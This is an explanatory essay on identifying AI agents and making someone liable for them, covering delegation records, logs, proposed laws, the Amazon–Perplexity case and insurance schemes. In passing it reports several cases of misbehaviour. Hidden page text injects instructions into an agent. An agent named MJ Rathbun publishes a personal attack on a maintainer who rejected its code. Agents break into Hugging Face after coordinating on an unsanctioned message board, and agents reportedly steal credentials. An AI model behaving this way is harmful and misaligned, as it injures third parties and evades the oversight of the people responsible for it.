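| Who is liable for a loss, and for how much? | The order of events and who controlled each | The legal basis, which a court decides |

Blycha and colleagues argue that existing technical protocols can show that an AI agent exists and had technical permission to act, but can't show who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. The distinction is sound. If a junior employee gives System C the password to the studio's purchasing account, the supplier's computer will accept the password whether or not she had authority to buy anything.

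Some banks have responded by blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts. Blycha and colleagues cite a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who said this was because there are no agreed standards for verifying an AI agent, establishing what the customer allowed it to do, and deciding who is liable.

### Credentials, delegations, mandates and logs

A credential for an AI agent is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that agent. System C's software keeps the private half of its key secret and signs messages with it. Anyone with the public half can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message. The ordinary software around the model should hold the private half, because prompt injection might lead the model to reveal it.

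The credential identifies an account but not how the agent using it will behave. The same key still works if the studio replaces the model or rewrites its standing instructions, so the record should include the version of each.

A signed delegation also states what the AI agent may do. The studio signs a list of limits that names System C's key, and System C attaches the list to its orders. If System C gives part of the job to another AI agent, it signs another list naming that agent's key. Whoever receives a request checks every signature in the chain and applies the strictest limit. Suppose the studio allows $3,000, System C passes on $500, and the second AI agent tries to pass on $800 to a third. The third agent can spend only $500. It can't use the studio's original list either, because that list doesn't name its key.

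This could have helped the hotel guest with the sesame allergy. If "no sesame" had been one of the signed limits, no later AI agent could have dropped it, although the last agent would still have needed a way to check whether a dressing contained sesame.

Requiring that each delegated limit be no higher than the one above it doesn't cap total spending. System C could give ten AI agents $500 each, and every delegation would be well under the $3,000 limit, but together they would allow $5,000. To prevent that, one piece of software has to keep a running total and refuse any payment that would push it over the limit.

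Signed payment mandates apply the same idea to purchases. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google launched in September 2025, a user who is present signs a mandate for the exact basket and price. If she'll be absent, she signs one in advance with conditions such as a maximum price. An advance mandate would have given the airline in the Denver example a signed $200 limit to check before it charged $480. But a mandate to pay is narrower than a contract. A valid mandate for $2,600 would have let System C make the first payment on the paper subscription, but it might not have included the payments for the other three quarters.

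A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. If someone deletes the entry in which System C accepted the annual plan, the fingerprint in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. The log's owner could hide the change by recalculating every later fingerprint, so the owner should regularly give the latest one to an outsider, such as an auditor.

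The log doesn't show whether the software recorded everything. The model shouldn't write the log, because even a perfect seal on System C's final report would only preserve a misleading summary.

### A delegation record for System C

The studio could write its record like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Principal | The design studio, with its company registration number |
| Approved by | The office manager, who may sign contracts for the studio |
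| AI agent | System C, with its public key, model version and version of its standing instructions |
| Task | Buy printer paper for the 13-week quarter |
| Powers | Compare suppliers, place orders and accept suppliers' terms |
| Spending limit | $3,000 in charges from 4 January to 4 April 2027 |
| Contract limit | No obligation to pay for anything after 4 April 2027 |
| Onward delegation | Price searches only, with no power to accept terms |
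| Expiry | 4 April 2027, or earlier if the studio withdraws the authority |
| Where to check | An address that shows whether the studio has withdrawn it |
| Signature | The office manager's |

Without the contract limit, the subscription is allowed, because its first charge is only $2,600. If the studio issues a new record each quarter with the same spending limit, the other three charges also go through, and the studio pays 4 × $2,600 = $10,400 without breaking the limit. If it lets the record expire in April, the later charges may fail, but the studio probably still owes them, because ending System C's authority to sign new contracts doesn't cancel one it has already signed.

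With the contract limit, the signing tool rejects the deal before any money is paid, because a 12-month plan starting on 4 January 2027 runs until 3 January 2028. A $3,000 limit on the total commitment would also have worked. But a limit of "13 weeks" might miss a 13-week contract that renews automatically unless the studio cancels, so the record refers to any obligation to pay after 4 April.

For this to work, the tool has to get the end date from the supplier in a fixed format. A model that has to find the date in 20 pages of terms may misread it, just as System B might misread a price. The tool should therefore refuse any contract whose end date it can't establish and pass the contract to the office manager.

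### What public bodies ask for

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage common standards for AI agents and research into their security and identity. In a concept paper the same month, it asked for comments on how organisations should identify AI agents, limit their access, link them to the people they act for, and log what they do. The paper focuses on AI agents inside organisations, where one employer can issue all the credentials. Identifying an agent from outside, like the one that attacked the gym's booking system, is harder because there is no shared employer to issue them. Neither the initiative nor the paper requires companies to do anything.

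Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that each AI agent have its own identity, tied to a person, department or supervising AI agent, and that organisations record whether the agent is acting for a particular user. It also recommends that they limit an agent's powers before deployment and make named people accountable for it. Tying an agent to a supervising AI agent helps trace it to a person only if the supervising agent is also tied to one in the record.

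US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would go further and create legal duties. Warner (2026), in *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, defines a "custodial user agent" as software that is "expressly authorized by a user" to deal with a large online platform for that user "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The definition has most of a delegation record built into it. Under the draft:

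- Companies that offer such AI agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).
- Each AI agent would have to keep real-time records of what it does and show them to the user on request.
- It could pass on its authority to another company's AI agent only with the user's express and specific permission, and the recipient would have the same duties.
- NIST would identify or write standards for verifiable, limited and revocable delegation.

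In return, platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers a month would have to give these AI agents access on fair terms. The studio's paper supplier is far smaller, so the bill wouldn't require it to accept System C or check its record.

Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it shortly afterwards. The firm points out that the bill doesn't settle when an AI agent binds its user, or who bears the loss when a properly identified AI agent exceeds its authority. If the bill passed, there would be better evidence in the studio's dispute over $10,400, but the same legal questions would remain.

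### Must an AI agent tell a website what it is?

Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting over this since November 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Browsers normally send each website a short text, called the user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would show when the Assistant was active. Amazon could have used such a string to block the Assistant.

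Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts, reasoning that it needed both Amazon's permission and the customers', according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused the order eight days later.

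On 4 August the appeals court cancelled it. The Act applies to "whoever" gains access, which the court read to mean a person. The court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), treats the Assistant as a tool and the user as the one who accesses Amazon with it. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, and sending instructions to the Assistant wasn't enough to count as Perplexity itself gaining access. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access.

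The ruling doesn't give AI agents a right to hide what they are. The court found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't have to decide whether anyone needed Amazon's permission. Smith left open whether a developer that controls its AI agent more closely might itself gain access, and whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. He also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

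Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which AI agents may enter (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). It accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, which could matter a good deal because the August ruling depended on what those servers did. The case is now back in the district court, which has not yet ruled on whether Amazon's terms can force an AI agent to identify itself.

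Amazon isn't waiting for one, and in the same week it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Shoppers who used Muse saw a notice that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's conditions. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon evidently recognised it anyway, so a large website may be able to detect an undeclared AI agent, though a small paper supplier probably can't.

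Amazon already knew which customer was shopping, because each one had logged in. The dispute is about identifying the software, which Perplexity could do with one line of text. That seems reasonable to require of an AI agent that spends money. But Amazon sells AI agents of its own, and a rule that makes rivals identify theirs also makes those agents easy to block. Warner's bill addresses this by combining registration with a right of access, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't cover an AI agent that controls the user's own browser, as Comet does.

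### What a record can't prove

Suppose the studio had issued its record without the contract limit. The record would correctly show that the office manager had authorized System C to accept suppliers' terms, that the authorization was still in force, and that the first payment was within budget. These facts would help the supplier. But a record shows who delegated authority and within what limits, not whether that person intended the agent's act.

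Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, arguing that there may be no traceable causal link between an AI agent's decision and any particular human. Different people own the model, the surrounding software and the tools, and the combination changes from one request to the next. He is probably right about some decisions. A delegation record can't create that link, but it makes the link matter less, because the studio can be bound to a deal under contract law without proof that anyone there caused System C to choose it.

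Credentials can also be stolen. A thief who copies System C's private key can sign orders that look exactly like the studio's. Keys that expire after ten minutes limit the damage far better than keys that last three months. AI agents may also steal credentials themselves. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 and, Blycha and colleagues report, alleged that the company let AI agents enter other organisations' systems partly through impersonation and stolen credentials.

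An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need to steal System C's key. If hidden text on the supplier's page leads System C to sign a one-year contract, it signs with its own key and every signature is valid. An investigator could find the cause only if the log preserved the page as System C received it.

### AI agents whose operators stay hidden

All these records depend on the operator agreeing to keep them. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home needs no account with its developer and can delete the only log.

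Even an AI agent with a public profile can have an unknown operator. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a change to Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps to maintain the library, rejected it. The AI agent then published an article attacking him personally. Shambaugh had the AI agent's name, its account on a code-sharing site and everything it had written, but still didn't know who was running it. Shambaugh says the operator later contacted him but stayed anonymous, and said the AI agent had switched between models from several companies. As a result, none of those companies could see everything it was doing.

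To sue for defamation, Shambaugh would first have had to ask a court to make the code-sharing site reveal what it knew about the account. That might have been a real name, or only a disposable email address.

The attack on Hugging Face ended differently. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that AI agents had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, METR later found that more than 1,200 AI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. Investigators could reconstruct the attack in this detail because a large company held the evidence and acknowledged the agents. An anonymous operator with the same tools would have had good reason not to keep the evidence or admit to running the agents.

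### Privacy objections

If System C shows the same identity to every supplier, the suppliers can combine their records to learn more about the studio's business. The loss of privacy is more serious for an individual. She might use one AI agent to order medicine, contact a divorce lawyer and book a trip, and a single permanent identifier would connect all three.

A register could add to this. Warner's June draft counts a person who runs an AI agent only for herself as a provider, so she would have to register with a federal agency before her software could use a platform's special interface, while someone doing the same shopping by hand would not. The draft does forbid AI agents from using people's data for advertising or profiling, and it lets a user have records of her AI agent's actions deleted. But she could use that right to delete evidence of what the agent did to somebody else.

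Anonymous posting also has legal protection that anonymous buying lacks. The US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995. A rule requiring every AI agent to publish its owner's name would identify people who use agents to write about a government or an employer they fear.

These objections are mostly about who sees the record, which engineers can limit. An issuer could check the principal's identity, keep the name, and give the AI agent a different identifier for each website. Each website would learn that the AI agent acts for a real person, and after a serious harm, a court could order the issuer to name that person. The issuer would hold a very sensitive list of names, which is a reason to have several issuers and to limit how long they keep their lists.

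The studio has a commercial reason to want something similar. A supplier who can see that System C may spend $3,000 has little reason to offer paper for $2,600. The supplier should instead be able to ask whether a particular offer is within System C's authority and get only a yes or no. The answer for the annual plan would be no, which would put the supplier on notice without revealing the budget.

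### When nobody can find a person

Suppose an anonymous AI agent breaks into a clinic's computers and deletes its appointments, and a patient who misses urgent treatment suffers $60,000 in losses. There are four main proposals for what should happen next:

| Fallback | Who would act or pay | Does it help if the operator is unknown? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on hosts and platforms | The companies whose services the AI agent used | Often, if they hold useful records |
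| Registration | The registered person | Only if someone registered the AI agent |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, or a shared fund | Yes, if there is a fund for untraced cases |
| Legal personality | The AI agent, from its own assets | Hardly ever |

#### Hosts and platforms

Even a model on a home computer needs an internet connection, and an AI agent that trades or posts usually needs accounts as well. The companies that supply these can check customers' identities, keep records and cut off access. EU law already requires online marketplaces to collect traders' names, addresses and identity documents before letting them sell to consumers.

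Burgess's argument partly supports such duties. He thinks responsibility lies with whoever is "downstream", meaning whoever receives an offer or request and can refuse it. By that reasoning, a website that lets unidentified AI agents make purchases has accepted a risk it could have declined. The argument applies less well to the clinic, which never agreed to receive anything, and it would be harsh on a patient who had no say in the clinic's security.

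Requiring hosts to keep records and respond quickly to court orders would be sensible. Making them pay for all the harm would be a much stronger measure, and a host that feared ruin might refuse all anonymous customers, including journalists and dissidents.

#### Registration

Blycha and colleagues want an independent public register that ties each AI agent to a legal person. They don't want AI companies to run it, because that would be a conflict of interest. They acknowledge that the more people join such a system, the more it reduces harm.

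Dishonest operators won't register, so a register helps mainly by letting others refuse AI agents that aren't on it. Car registration works this way because a police officer can see when a car has no number plate. An unregistered AI agent is harder to spot, since it can click through a website as a person does. A bank that offers a separate interface for AI agents can refuse unregistered ones there, but it would also have to stop them from using the interface meant for humans.

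#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance is the only one of the four that could pay the patient without anyone finding the operator. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by untraced or uninsured drivers, and motor insurers have to fund it. An equivalent fund for AI agents could charge everyone who registers one. If 100 people a year each lost $60,000 to untraced agents, the fund would need $6 million a year, or $3 for each of two million registered agents.

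The real figures could be very different, because car accidents mostly happen one at a time, while a flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of losses in one afternoon. Insurers are already wary. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, began offering them wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. A government that made insurance compulsory might therefore have to cap claims or cover the largest losses itself. The fund would also charge honest users for harm done by people who never paid in, just as insured motorists already pay for harm done by uninsured drivers.

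#### Legal personality

An AI agent that was a legal person could own money and pay damages from it. The economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, cited by Blycha and colleagues, describe two ways to make AI agents accountable: tie each one to a legally responsible human, or make it a legal person with assets that a court can seize. Burgess suggests that the law could hold AI agents responsible where tracing them to a person becomes impractical, and imagines the law treating them first as objects, then as minors, and eventually as responsible individuals.

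This does little for the patient. A court could collect from an AI agent only if somebody had identified it and given it money, and an operator who wanted to stay hidden would do neither. If the law required every AI agent to hold enough assets or insurance, that requirement would protect people, and legislators could impose it without creating a new kind of legal person. A company could also put a risky AI agent into a legal shell with $1,000 and leave injured people with only that to claim.

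Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law against it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. These laws block the most direct way for a company to make its software the defendant.

They may not block an indirect one. Since 2021, Wyoming has let people form limited liability companies for "decentralized autonomous organizations", which run partly on software. The company, not the software, is the legal person. But Blycha and colleagues cite the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that ordinary company statutes already let an operating agreement give legal effect to an algorithm's decisions. If he is right, an AI agent could direct a company without being a legal person itself, and someone tracing its acts would find a properly registered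 company with no human making the decisions. Idaho's law wouldn't obviously prevent that. Requiring every company to name a human who answers for its software would come closer to preventing it.
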